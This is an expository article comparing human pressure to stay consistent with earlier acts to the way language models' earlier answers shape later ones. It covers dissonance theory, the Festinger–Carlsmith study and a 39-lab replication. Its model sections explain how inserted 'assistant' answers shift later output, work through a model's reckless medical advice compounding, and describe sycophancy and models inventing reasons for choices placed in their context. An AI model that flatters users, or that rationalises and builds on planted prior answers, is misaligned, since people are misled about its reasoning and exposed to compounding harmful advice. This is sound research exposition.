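# Pressure to stay consistent with past actions, in people and in language models

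## The claim and the terms it uses

Self-consistency pressure is any influence that makes an agent's later attitudes, answers or acts agree with its earlier ones. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s, and researchers now look for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A common view is that the pressure helps keep a person's values steady over the years. A language model's earlier answers may influence its later ones within the same conversation, but a new conversation normally starts without them.

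Suppose a town plans to build a bypass. A resident with no strong view signs a neighbour's petition against it, mostly out of politeness. Months later she speaks against the road at a council meeting and, when asked, says she has opposed it from the start. Now suppose a user asks a language model whether the town should build the bypass. The model answers no, and when the user objects, it answers no again and adds reasons. The next morning the user opens a new conversation with the same, unaltered model and asks the question in the same words, and this time the model recommends building the road.

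In *Cached Selves*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Salamon and Rayhawk say that the brain builds a person's self-image from what it remembers them saying and doing. They say people who state something without obvious outside pressure are therefore liable to believe it later, even if they were lying or a salesperson tricked them into saying it. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes the main competing explanations for this effect, including cognitive dissonance (conflict between beliefs is uncomfortable, so people resolve it) and self-perception (people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour).

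Salamon and Rayhawk worry that the effect fixes people in whatever position they happened to take first, good or bad. They quote Robert Cialdini, a psychologist of persuasion, who is rarely willing to sign a petition even for a cause he supports. "Stabiliser" is therefore a neutral term here, since this kind of pressure would hold in place both good values and views that somebody picked up by accident.

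### Five propositions

The argument that language models lack something that steadies human values has five parts. The sections below test each of them.

1. Past acts reinforce human values. Having acted on a value makes a person more likely to hold it and to act on it again.
2. This reinforcement requires remembering the act.
3. Language models show a similar pressure within a conversation.
4. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.
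5. Language models therefore lack one stabiliser of human values.

The claim about human values needs checking before it is used to support anything else. Since 2021, *Cached Selves* has opened with a warning that most studies of priming, a related effect in which a passing experience sways later judgment, probably failed when other researchers repeated them. The essay also warns against adopting its advice on the strength of the studies it cites.

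The memory requirement is probably the easiest part to overlook. Signing a petition can leave a person with an episodic memory, a memory of that particular event in her life. It can also change her attitude or start a habit, and either effect might outlast the memory. If people who cannot recall an act still shift towards it, the requirement fails as stated. The argument could then use a weaker premise, that the act must leave *some* lasting trace in the agent. That would be enough for the comparison with models, because an ordinary conversation leaves no trace in the model itself.

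One source of the idea that models are under this pressure within a conversation is *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), which looked for the patterns of consistency that psychologists describe in people in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whether the resemblance is real matters because, if models have no such pressure, starting a new conversation doesn't remove any, and giving a model its old transcripts wouldn't create any.

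*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) gives a strong version of the claim that nothing carries over. A model that gave harmful advice in one session does not remember it in the next and has no commitment to correcting it, so there is "no moral history" inside the model. The paper also acknowledges that developers can add external memory, such as databases and logs, and that a deployed system has a kind of history spread across its training data, its weights and the company's safety policies.

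Even if the rest of the argument holds, its conclusion covers only one stabiliser, and models may have others. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company acknowledges that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. It still tries to give Claude a stable identity through training. The missing stabiliser may matter little if that training works well enough, but could matter a lot if it works badly.

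### What a model reads when it answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that a developer adjusts during training. In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change the weights, regardless of its length or content. A developer may later train a new version on old conversations, but that happens outside the conversation and produces different weights.

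The model handles text as tokens. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, an article from the University of Melbourne, defines a token as a chunk of text, roughly a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A model's own output therefore starts to influence its later output by the second word of an answer, before anyone asks a follow-up question.

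A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. The maximum size of the context is called the context window, which OpenAI's developer guide defines as the most tokens a single request can use, counting the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning. Early models could take in one or two thousand tokens, according to Pursuit, and some current systems can take in one or two million, enough for entire books or months of conversation.

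A language model reads the conversation anew for each reply, though the chat looks continuous to the person typing. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, says that the developer always sends the full conversational history. When a user types a tenth message, the software sends it along with the nine before it and all the replies. Both companies also offer services that store the conversation so that the developer need not resend it. The model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI charges for all the previous tokens in a chain of responses as fresh input.

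Because everything arrives as one sequence, role labels mark who wrote each part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, lists five: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for messages from whoever built the application, "user" for messages from the person typing, "tool" for the output of programs, and "assistant" for the model's own messages.

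The application, not the model, sets these labels. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers, states that messages with the assistant label "are presumed to have been generated by the model". That presumption can be false, because OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never produced. Anthropic also permits these "synthetic assistant messages". An inserted answer is one that experimenters place in the model's earlier turn in this way. Much of the research on models depends on inserted answers, because they let an experimenter give the same model a past "yes" in one run and a past "no" in another, whatever the model would have chosen.

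If an inserted answer has the same wording as one the model actually gave, the two are the same tokens under the same label, and in the simplest setting they lead to exactly the same computation. Reasoning is a partial exception, because some models write it out before they answer and some applications feed it back in on later turns, while an inserted answer would normally come without any. This has no close human equivalent. An experimenter might get a person to believe that she signed a petition she never saw, but it would take a lot of work.

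OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority to instruct the model, and it directs the model not to let its previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. The document describes intended behavior, and OpenAI notes that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Experiments are needed to show how much earlier answers actually sway later ones.

A reset means starting a new conversation without the text of earlier ones. It removes the user's messages, the model's answers, any tool results and any reasoning the application had kept. The model's weights don't change, and the software usually sends the same standing instructions from the company and the developer again at the start. Something like a partial reset can also happen partway through a conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it,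 prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

Persistent memory counteracts the reset by storing notes, summaries or records from earlier conversations and putting some of them back into the context of a later one. Loomba and Leong (2026), writing for the law firm ZwillGen in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, say that an AI system that remembers its user is one designed to read selected notes. Those notes are only one influence among several in the context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's identity has no dedicated store and that the system rebuilds it each time from tokens in the context, alongside task instructions, user queries and retrieved documents. The paper adds that parts of the identity can be present and have no effect.

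Here, "persistent memory" means stored text that returns to the context. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an essay on future AI agents, defines memory more broadly as learning during deployment that persists beyond a single session. That definition would also cover a system whose weights changed with use.

The notes could restore self-consistency pressure across conversations only if they record something close to a past act of the model's own, such as "The assistant advised against the bypass", and not just a fact about the user, such as "The user opposes the bypass". Even then, the model may see the note as a report in its standing instructions, without an assistant label.

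### Four things that are easy to confuse

In the earlier example, the model answers no, the user objects, and the model answers no again. At least four different things could explain the second no, though the model may appear to be sticking to its position.

One possible explanation is consistency with the model's own past act, where an earlier "no" makes a later "no" more likely because the text attributes the earlier one to the model. If so, the same words should have less effect when they are labeled as the user's or appear inside a quoted document.

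Another possible explanation is repetition. Models learn from text in which words and phrases recur, so a "no" anywhere nearby might raise the chance of another "no", whoever wrote it. An experimenter can separate this from consistency by changing the question. After the model answers "no" to whether the town should build the road, the experimenter could ask whether the road would do more harm than good. A "yes" would then be consistent with the first answer, but repetition would still make a "no" more likely.

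When the user's opinion and the model's earlier answer both favour the same response, a model that gives that response may also be agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from pressure to stay consistent by the source of the pressure. Armstrong inserts a yes or a no as the model's answer to one question, then asks a different question about the same thing. The two versions of the conversation differ in a single token, and nobody in them expresses an opinion or asks the model to agree with itself. In the bypass example, the user argued for the road, so sycophancy would have pushed the model towards yes.

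Finally, the model may simply tend to answer no. The same weights produce every answer, so answers can be similar across separate conversations without one influencing the next. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) notes that random sampling can give different answers to the same query on different runs. This happens less often when one answer is much more probable than the others. If a model answers no to the bypass question 55% of the time and yes 45% of the time, two fresh conversations will disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about half the time. At 98% and 2%, they will disagree about 4% of the time. The second model would seem to have firm convictions, even with no memory and no self-consistency pressure. To show that an earlier answer had any effect, an experimenter has to compare the model with a copy that is given the same objection without having answered before.

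(Machine-learning researchers also use "self-consistency" as the name of a method that samples many answers to one question and takes the most common. That is a different thing again.)

Studies of people have the same problem. Most people who sign a petition against a road already dislike the road, and would probably still dislike it if the neighbour had never asked them to sign. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore reveals little about the effect of signing. Researchers need to choose at random whom to ask, then compare everyone who was asked, including those who refused, with everyone who was not.

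### Replications, effect sizes and log-odds

Three technical terms recur in the evidence.

A replication repeats an earlier experiment on new participants, models or questions to see whether the result appears again. If a large, careful replication fails, that is good reason to trust the original result less. It does not prove the original false, because the replication may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the original in a detail that matters.

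An effect size measures how big a difference is. The usual one in psychology, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If people who signed a petition rate a cause 6 out of 10 on average, people who did not sign rate it 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5, a medium effect by Cohen's rule of thumb.

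For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds of a yes answer is the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no: ln(*p*(yes) / *p*(no)). It is 0 when the two are equally likely, about 1.4 when yes has an 80% chance, and about −1.4 when yes has a 20% chance. Log-odds can therefore show an earlier answer's effect on a model even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

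## Theories of why earlier acts shape later ones

Signing a petition against a bypass might turn someone against it for several reasons. The signature may clash uncomfortably with what she thought before, she may treat it as a clue to her own opinion, or she may worry that the neighbours will think her fickle if she changes sides. Psychologists have built theories around each of these reasons. The choice between these theories matters for the comparison with language models, because a model could plausibly use its earlier answers as clues, but it is much less obvious that it could feel discomfort about them.

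### Cognitive dissonance

The social psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Its basic unit is an item of knowledge or opinion that a person holds about the world, herself or her own behaviour. Two items are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "I signed a petition against the road" and "the road would be good for the town" are dissonant. "I signed" and "my neighbour was waiting on the doorstep" are consonant, because the second helps to explain the first. Most pairs of items are unrelated, and so neither dissonant nor consonant.

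The amount of dissonance depends on the proportion of what the person knows that conflicts with the act, weighted by importance. If *D* is the total weight of the dissonant items and *C* the total weight of the consonant ones, this proportion is *D* / (*D* + *C*). Suppose the resident's private support for the road has a weight of 6 and her wish to be polite a weight of 2, so the proportion is 6/8, or 0.75. If the neighbour also gives her $500 for signing, and the money has a weight of 10, the proportion falls to 6/18, or 0.33. The theory gives no procedure for measuring these weights, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

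Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compares dissonance to hunger because both are unpleasant states that people are driven to relieve. They can reduce dissonance by changing one of the clashing items, adding new items that fit the act, or deciding that the matter isn't important. When someone has made a public statement and can't take it back, the easiest item to change is usually the private opinion. The theory's best-known prediction follows from this: people who receive a small reward for speaking against their own view will change it more than people who receive a large one. The large reward justifies the act, which leaves less dissonance to reduce. By the same reasoning, someone who gives up a temptation under a mild threat has little to justify the sacrifice, so she should come to want the thing less.

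The prediction applies only when the act is hard to undo. A resident who can phone the neighbour and take her name off the petition can reduce the dissonance that way, and her opinion may not change. In Festinger's theory, the item less resistant to change is the one that changes. A weak opinion should therefore shift towards the act. If the act conflicts with a value connected to many of her other beliefs, she should keep the value, and will probably regret the act or explain it away. So dissonance would help preserve values that are already firm, but would do much less to stop a careless act from changing a weak one.

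### Threats to the self

Festinger's student Elliot Aronson thought that the clash had to involve the person's view of himself. *Taking a Closer Look* (Thibodeau and Aronson, 1992) describes this early revision, in which dissonance arises when something violates an important part of the self-concept. On this view, a liar is troubled by the conflict between "I misled someone" and "I am an honest person". Someone who already sees himself as a liar should feel little dissonance after lying and have little reason to change his mind. Aronson's version is called "self-consistency", which is narrower than self-consistency pressure because it covers only clashes with the self-concept.

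Aronson's theory probably comes closest to the everyday idea that people live up to their values, but it doesn't imply that they always do. A person who has lied to someone can restore her view of herself by being more honest in future, or by deciding that the lie was harmless, which makes the next lie easier.

Claude Steele went further, arguing in his theory of self-affirmation that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, not to be consistent. Acting against their own opinions is one of many things that can threaten this self-image, and they can restore it in an unrelated part of life. The resident who regrets signing might feel better after an afternoon coaching the school football team, and then have no need to change her opinion of the road.

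Steele and Thomas Liu tested this in *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation* (1983). In the first of three experiments, 76 students wrote essays against their own views. Before reporting their attitudes, some completed a questionnaire about an unrelated value that was important to them, and their attitudes did not shift towards their essays. Students who completed the same questionnaire but did not hold the value shifted as usual. The questionnaire did nothing to reconcile the essay with the student's opinion, so Steele and Liu concluded that a need for consistency is not part of the motive. Two further experiments, with 24 students each, had similar results, though chance can have a large effect in samples that small.

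A defender of Festinger could reply that thinking about an important value may make the essay seem trivial, and that Festinger had already listed treating a matter as unimportant as a way to reduce dissonance. An earlier paper, *Making the Dissonant Act Unreflective of Self* (Steele and Liu, 1981), gives this reply some support. Steele and Liu predicted less attitude change when people expected a later chance to affirm the value they had contradicted, because the act would then seem less revealing of the self and so less important.

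Later work complicates Steele's account without restoring Festinger's. *When bad things happen to good feedback* argues that an affirmation can backfire if it concerns the same standard that the person has just violated. Praising someone's honesty shortly after she has lied reminds her of the standard she broke, which should increase her need to justify herself. This fits Aronson's account better, because in it the particular standard matters. In *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations*, participants affirmed a value and then received feedback that contradicted the affirmation. Their discomfort returned in one experiment, and their attitudes changed more after the contradiction in another. The affirmation seems to have relieved the dissonance only temporarily.

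If Steele is right, past acts do not stabilise values very reliably, because whether an act changes a person's attitude would depend on what else they feel good about at the time.

### Self-perception

Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their inner states partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances, an explanation that requires no discomfort or threat. When the internal cues are weak or ambiguous, the person "is functionally in the same position as an outside observer". *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) quotes these postulates from a 1972 statement.

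Suppose someone asks the resident what she thinks of the bypass, and she has never given it much thought. She remembers that she signed the petition and that nobody paid her, so she concludes that she must be against the road. An acquaintance who had watched her sign would conclude the same. If the neighbour had paid her $500, neither of them could learn much from the signature. Bem therefore predicts, as Festinger does, that a small reward will change attitudes more than a large one. He argues that a large reward makes the act less informative about the person's attitude, whereas Festinger argues that it makes the act more comfortable.

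Bem supported the theory by describing to observers what participants in dissonance experiments had done and asking the observers to judge the participants' attitudes. According to *Self perception theory*, an encyclopedia article, the observers judged those attitudes correctly without access to the participants' thoughts or moods, so the participants may have reached their attitudes in the same way. This match is suggestive, but two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Bem also held that a mismatch between observers and participants has no bearing on whether the theory is valid, because the experimenters may have left an important cue out of the description. Greenwald points out that the method can therefore support the theory but can't count against it.

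### Commitment and the social reward for consistency

The psychologist Robert Cialdini focuses more on the conditions that make people stick to a position than on any single underlying mechanism. In his 1984 book *Influence*, he argues that taking a stand creates internal and social pressure to act consistently with it. He says commitments work best when people act rather than merely agree, do so in public, put in some effort, and believe they chose freely.

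Some of the pressure comes from reputation. People tend to regard someone who keeps changing her mind as confused or two-faced, and to associate consistency with strength and honesty. A resident who has spoken against a proposed bypass at a council meeting would lose standing by supporting it the next week. Consistency also saves effort, since someone who has settled a question doesn't have to think it through again.

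Social reward can produce consistent behaviour with no change of private opinion. The resident might vote for the road in a secret ballot and go on opposing it at meetings. Over years this could still look like a stable value, particularly to people who only see her in public. (Identity-based motivation, another theory, ties the effect of past acts to whichever of a person's identities the situation brings to mind.)

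### Observations that could separate the theories

The theories' predictions overlap so much that many experiments fit all of them. For example, they mostly predict little change when a person had no choice about the act. Forced behaviour is weak evidence about the person (Bem), comes with an excellent justification (Festinger), and commits her less (Cialdini). Varying perceived choice does help to rule out a simpler explanation, that people who write an essay against their own view persuade themselves with their own arguments. People ordered to write the essay also come up with arguments, so if only volunteers shift, the arguments alone can't be the cause.

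Anonymous answers can help test whether earlier acts change people's private opinions. If people only want to look consistent, those acts should affect their answers less when no one can connect the answers to them. Festinger describes an experiment by Arthur Cohen in which participants wrote essays against their own opinions and then gave their real views on an unsigned questionnaire. A shift under those conditions would be hard to explain by reputation alone, although participants may still suspect that the experimenter can identify them.

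Festinger's and Bem's theories differ on the role of a person's earlier attitude, so varying its strength seems to offer a good way to test one against the other. Bem's theory applies when internal cues are weak, and someone with a strong opinion shouldn't need to consult her own behaviour. Festinger's theory needs a prior opinion for the act to clash with. In the early 1970s two teams tried to use this difference, and Greenwald shows why their experiments didn't settle the matter. In both, students chose to write essays opposing student control of the curriculum, and the experimenters made some of the students more aware of their original opinion. Snyder and Ebbesen had them think about it before writing, and the results mostly favoured Bem. Ross and Shulman reminded them of it after they had written, and the results favoured Festinger.

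Greenwald objects to the predictions, not the data. Both teams said that dissonance theory predicted more change when students had their original opinion in mind, because the clash would be more obvious. But a dissonance theorist could also predict less change, because an opinion someone has just thought through is harder to shift. Bem's theory is equally flexible. A person who marches for abortion rights reveals something about her views, but a priest with a long record of opposing abortion who joins the same march seems to reveal much more. So a clear prior opinion might make contrary behaviour more informative. Greenwald concludes that attitude measurements alone cannot decide between the two theories, because supporters of either can always say that the experiment failed to create the right conditions.

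Bem makes an exception for bodily and other effects that go beyond what people report thinking. Discomfort is therefore important evidence, because dissonance should involve some tension and Bem's inference needs none. *Self perception theory* describes an experiment in which participants took a placebo and some were told it would make them tense. Among people with a free choice about the act, those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes. The natural explanation is that they felt real discomfort and blamed the pill for it. If they had only been drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, what they were told about the pill should have made no difference.

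The same article reports a compromise in which dissonance applies when people act against clear attitudes, and self-perception applies when their attitudes are vague or weak. That seems to me a reasonable reading of the evidence on tension, but it also makes the pair of theories harder to refute.

### What the person has to remember

All of these theories require some record of the act, but at different times. In Festinger's theory, the person has to know about her act while the dissonance lasts, but not after her opinion has changed. Aronson's and Steele's theories require the same knowledge, and also that she have some view of herself that the act threatens.

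She might make Bem's inference much later, when somebody asks for her opinion, and would then need to recall the act. She might also have made it on the day she signed and remember only the conclusion. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, argue that after people choose between two items, their preferences change when they have to rate the items again, not straight after the choice. They consider this closer to self-perception than to Festinger's account.

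The social pressure Cialdini describes doesn't require the person to remember the earlier act. If the resident has forgotten the petition, the neighbour can remind her, and she may feel obliged to act consistently with it even if she still can't recall signing. Dissonance may not always require an act of one's own. Cooper's *Cognitive Dissonance* reviews research on vicarious dissonance, which people feel on behalf of a fellow group member.

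### An earlier answer as evidence about the speaker

The usual theory for language models resembles Bem's. Models learn from text by a great many writers, but most passages have a single writer. A model can predict the rest of a passage better if it uses the beginning to estimate what kind of person is writing. Once the context contains an answer labeled as the assistant's, that answer is evidence about the speaker whose words the model will predict next.

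Suppose speakers are either careful or reckless, and a speaker has a 10% chance of being reckless at the start of a conversation. A user asks about a prescribed medicine, and the assistant tells her to stop taking it without consulting a doctor. If a reckless speaker gives this sort of answer 60% of the time and a careful one 3% of the time, the answer is 20 times as likely from a reckless speaker. By Bayes' rule, each such answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is reckless by 20, so the first raises them from 1:9 to 20:9 and a second raises them to 400:9.

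| Point in the conversation | Probability of a reckless speaker | Chance that the next answer is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.10 | 9% |
| After one reckless answer | 0.69 | 42% |
| After two | 0.98 | 59% |
| After a reset | 0.10 | 9% |

In this example, prediction alone makes the model consistent. It has no wish to agree with itself, and nothing in it needs to resemble discomfort. The probability that the speaker is reckless also falls more slowly than it rose, because a reckless speaker gives acceptable answers 40% of the time, so one acceptable answer is only weak evidence of a careful speaker. After a single reckless answer, it takes four acceptable ones to bring that probability back below 0.10.

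The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If training has made a reckless speaker very improbable, say 0.001, one bad answer raises the probability only to about 0.02, but a second raises it to 0.29 and a third to 0.89. Such training could make a model robust to an isolated slip but still vulnerable to several in a row.

The example also shows why it matters whether the model produces the first answer or an experimenter inserts it. When the model produces it, about 9% of conversations begin with a reckless answer, which raises the probability of a reckless speaker to 0.69. The other 91% begin with an acceptable answer, which lowers that probability to about 0.04, and the average is still 0.10. The model's own answers make conversations diverge without making the model more reckless on average. An experimenter who inserts the reckless answer into every conversation raises the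 average to 0.69. Inserting answers can therefore show how strongly an earlier answer affects later ones, but not how often that effect causes problems in ordinary use. Starting a new conversation can also raise the probability of a reckless speaker, since five acceptable answers lower it to about 0.001 and a new conversation returns it to 0.10.

This is an idealisation. Real speakers don't come in two kinds, successive answers aren't independent pieces of evidence, and no one has shown that models follow Bayes' rule exactly. A model could also be consistent for other reasons, such as a habit of repeating nearby words, or training that rewarded replies for not contradicting earlier ones. Finding out whether anything inside a model corresponds to an estimate of the speaker would require measuring its internal activity.

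### Where the likeness to self-perception ends

In both accounts, an act is evidence of a disposition, but weaker evidence when circumstances explain the act. If a user asks an assistant to write a villain's lines for a play, reckless advice in those lines is weak evidence about the assistant, much as a signature given for $500 is weak evidence about the resident. A model might therefore be more consistent after a "free choice" than after an instruction simply because the free choice is more informative. That result would look like human dissonance, and Greenwald's warning about attitude measurements would apply to it at least as strongly.

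However, Bem was describing people who have other sources of information about their own opinions. If the resident already has a definite feeling about the road, she does not need to infer her opinion from the petition. A model's training might play a similar role by making some kinds of speaker much more likely than others, but it gives the model a starting point for the inference, not a feeling to consult.

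The resident also exists whether or not she draws conclusions about herself. In the model's case, the "speaker" may be only a pattern that helps predict the text, and that pattern could apply just as well to a character in a story or to an answer that somebody else wrote under the assistant label. A person can be wrong about what she did, but she did do something, and it may have had other lasting effects on her. Once she has concluded that she opposes the road, she can also keep that conclusion after forgetting the reason for it, whereas a model has no such conclusion to keep after a reset.

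### Deferred commitment

A model may stick to an answer without having already held the view it expresses. Shkolnikov (2026) shows this with a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 7.

For a standard language model with fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's state. Suppose the model is asked to think of a number and name it at the end of a game. The software always picks the most probable token until the last question, so every run has the same text, and then picks at random when the model has to name its number. Some runs will give 7 and others 3 or 8. Because the model's state was the same in every run before the last question, it couldn't have contained a 7 in one run and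 a 3 in another. The number was chosen only when the software picked the token. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice had already been made.

The argument rules out a choice that differs between identical runs, but a model could still have a default number that is the same in every run. The argument also doesn't cover a system that writes private reasoning before saying "DONE", since that text could contain the number.

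Shkolnikov ran a version of the game with ten numbered options on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models had only an instruction to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten options, which suggests they had not settled on a shared favourite. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could stick to a secret choice when the context contained one. Shkolnikov also had software pick an option at random and add it to the conversation. The models then favoured that option in about 99% of cases.

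After a random pick, the models gave reasons that fitted it but could not have caused it. When the context contained both a choice and a reason from the beginning, they gave the original reason. The distinction also affects how to interpret earlier research in which Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a game and took the changing answers to be changing beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no secret, and almost none when it did.

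In a separate experiment on concealment, Shkolnikov let the models reason in writing before answering. About 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before the point of measurement, so the measurement partly reflected the models' agreement with what they had just written. Shkolnikov therefore cut each text off before the first sentence that committed the model to an answer.

In the bypass conversation, the model may have been almost as likely to say "yes" as "no", and may then have produced reasons to fit its answer. If so, its second "no" would be good evidence that the first was in the context, but poor evidence that the model opposed the road before anyone asked.

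## Experiments in which people argue against their own view

In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers get people to say or write something they disagree with and then ask what they really think. The best-known evidence for cognitive dissonance comes from this procedure. In 2024 a large team repeated it with thousands of students and did not find the result most closely tied to the theory.

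### A dull hour and a paid lie

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) recruited 71 male students at Stanford University for a study supposedly about performance. Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray with one hand, emptying the tray and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and took notes, but the tasks were meant only to bore the student.

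The experimenter then pretended that the study was over. He said that a hired helper told some students beforehand that the tasks were enjoyable, and that he was comparing them with students who had heard nothing. He said the helper couldn't come that day and asked the student to fill in and stay on call for the future. He offered some students $1 and others $20. Those who agreed went to talk to a young woman in the waiting room, who was secretly working for the experimenter. She said a friend had told her the experiment was boring, and most of the students assured her that it was interesting. A control group did the tasks but never met her.

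Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The interview appeared to be part of a separate survey by the psychology department. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group. The smaller payment produced a more favourable opinion, as Festinger's theory predicted.

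Each group had only 20 students. The reported statistics imply a *d* of about 0.7 for the difference between $1 and $20, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could have been anywhere from close to zero to very large.

Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 students from the analysis, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, which left 60. Most of the 11 were suspicious or refused the job. Two told the woman that the experiment was boring, and one asked for her phone number so that he could explain things to her later. These three more honest students were all in the $1 group. If they had been included and each had rated the tasks −3, that group's average would have fallen from 1.35 to about 0.8.

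*The legacy of social psychology* (Heino, 2016) recommends teaching students to check classic studies for themselves, with tools such as the GRIM test, which shows whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. The main ratings pass this test, but one of the other averages does not. The control group's average answer when asked whether they would take part in a similar experiment was −0.62, but twenty whole-number ratings can only average to a multiple of 0.05. The discrepancy is probably harmless, since a single student answering halfway between two numbers would explain it.

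Festinger and Carlsmith also checked a rival explanation, that students paid $1 had tried harder to make the tasks sound appealing and so convinced themselves. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so extra effort by the $1 students can't explain the result.

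### From payment to choice

Researchers later varied how free participants felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid, because critics had found other explanations for the effect of money. They also began to favour short essays over spoken lies. A typical experiment asks students to write in favour of higher tuition fees, supposedly to help a university committee. In the "high-choice" condition, the experimenter reminds them that they are free to refuse. In the "low-choice" condition, he tells them to begin. Dissonance theory predicts that the high-choice students will move further towards the position in the essay, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Steele and Liu used this kind of essay in their self-affirmation experiments.

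Researchers came to define the effect as the difference between students who were given a choice about arguing against their own view and students who were not, because such a difference would show that the students had not merely persuaded themselves. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) cites two reviews of the earlier experiments, which put the average effect at *d* = 0.81 and *d* = 0.51.

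They chose to repeat a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Unlike many other experiments, it measured attitudes both before and after the essay and had two control groups. But it had only ten students per group, and its effect of *d* = 2.40 is implausibly large. The average difference in height between men and women is usually put at a little under *d* = 2.

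### The 39-laboratory replication

The replication involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. In nearly all the laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees. At the University of Bergen it was about harder exams, and at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran it was about classes at 6 a.m.

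In 37 of the laboratories, students first gave their opinion of the fee increase in a survey, on average a little over two weeks before the main session. At that session they did an unrelated task and then read that a university committee wanted arguments for and against the increase. The committee already had enough arguments against it, so they were to write only arguments in favour. High-choice students heard that taking part was "completely up to you", agreed aloud, and signed a form saying they would get their credit or payment whether or not they wrote anything. Low-choice students were told to start. A third group, also under high choice, wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for future committees.

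Everyone had between three and five minutes to write. Immediately afterwards they rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 9.

The main comparison included 3,822 people after exclusions, mostly of students who were about to leave the university or had guessed the study's purpose. The instructions affected how free students felt. On a scale from 1 to 9, the high-choice essay writers rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 on average and the low-choice writers at 4.44 (*d* = 0.77, interval 0.69 to 0.84). But the two groups' attitudes to the policy were almost identical, averaging 2.60 and 2.66 respectively. Students who had written the neutral essay averaged 2.14.

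| Measure | High choice vs low choice, *d* (95% interval) | High-choice essay vs neutral essay, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude after the essay | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) |
| Change since the earlier survey | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |
| Attitude after the essay, without students who refused or ignored the instructions | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.40) |
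| Average of four attitude questions | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.04) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) |

Choice made no detectable difference on any measure, and every interval in the first column lies well below the effects of 0.51 and 0.81 in the earlier reviews. Writing the essay had a modest effect. High-choice writers moved by 1.00 point from the earlier survey, but the neutral group, who wrote nothing in favour of the policy, moved by 0.47, so the essay accounts for about half a point. The writers had been very strongly opposed to higher fees, and they remained firmly opposed, though slightly less so.

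### Whether the low-choice students felt free

The psychologists Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones published a commentary criticizing the replication. Their main objection is that the low-choice students didn't really lack choice. These students' average choice rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for their essays, experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes just as the high-choice students did. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply.

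Sleegers and colleagues compared the replication with 61 earlier studies that had reported perceived choice. The replication's low-choice rating was indeed higher than usual, but the rating was even higher in nine of the earlier studies, whose results had still been interpreted as support for the theory. They add that nobody has established how much freedom a person must feel before dissonance sets in.

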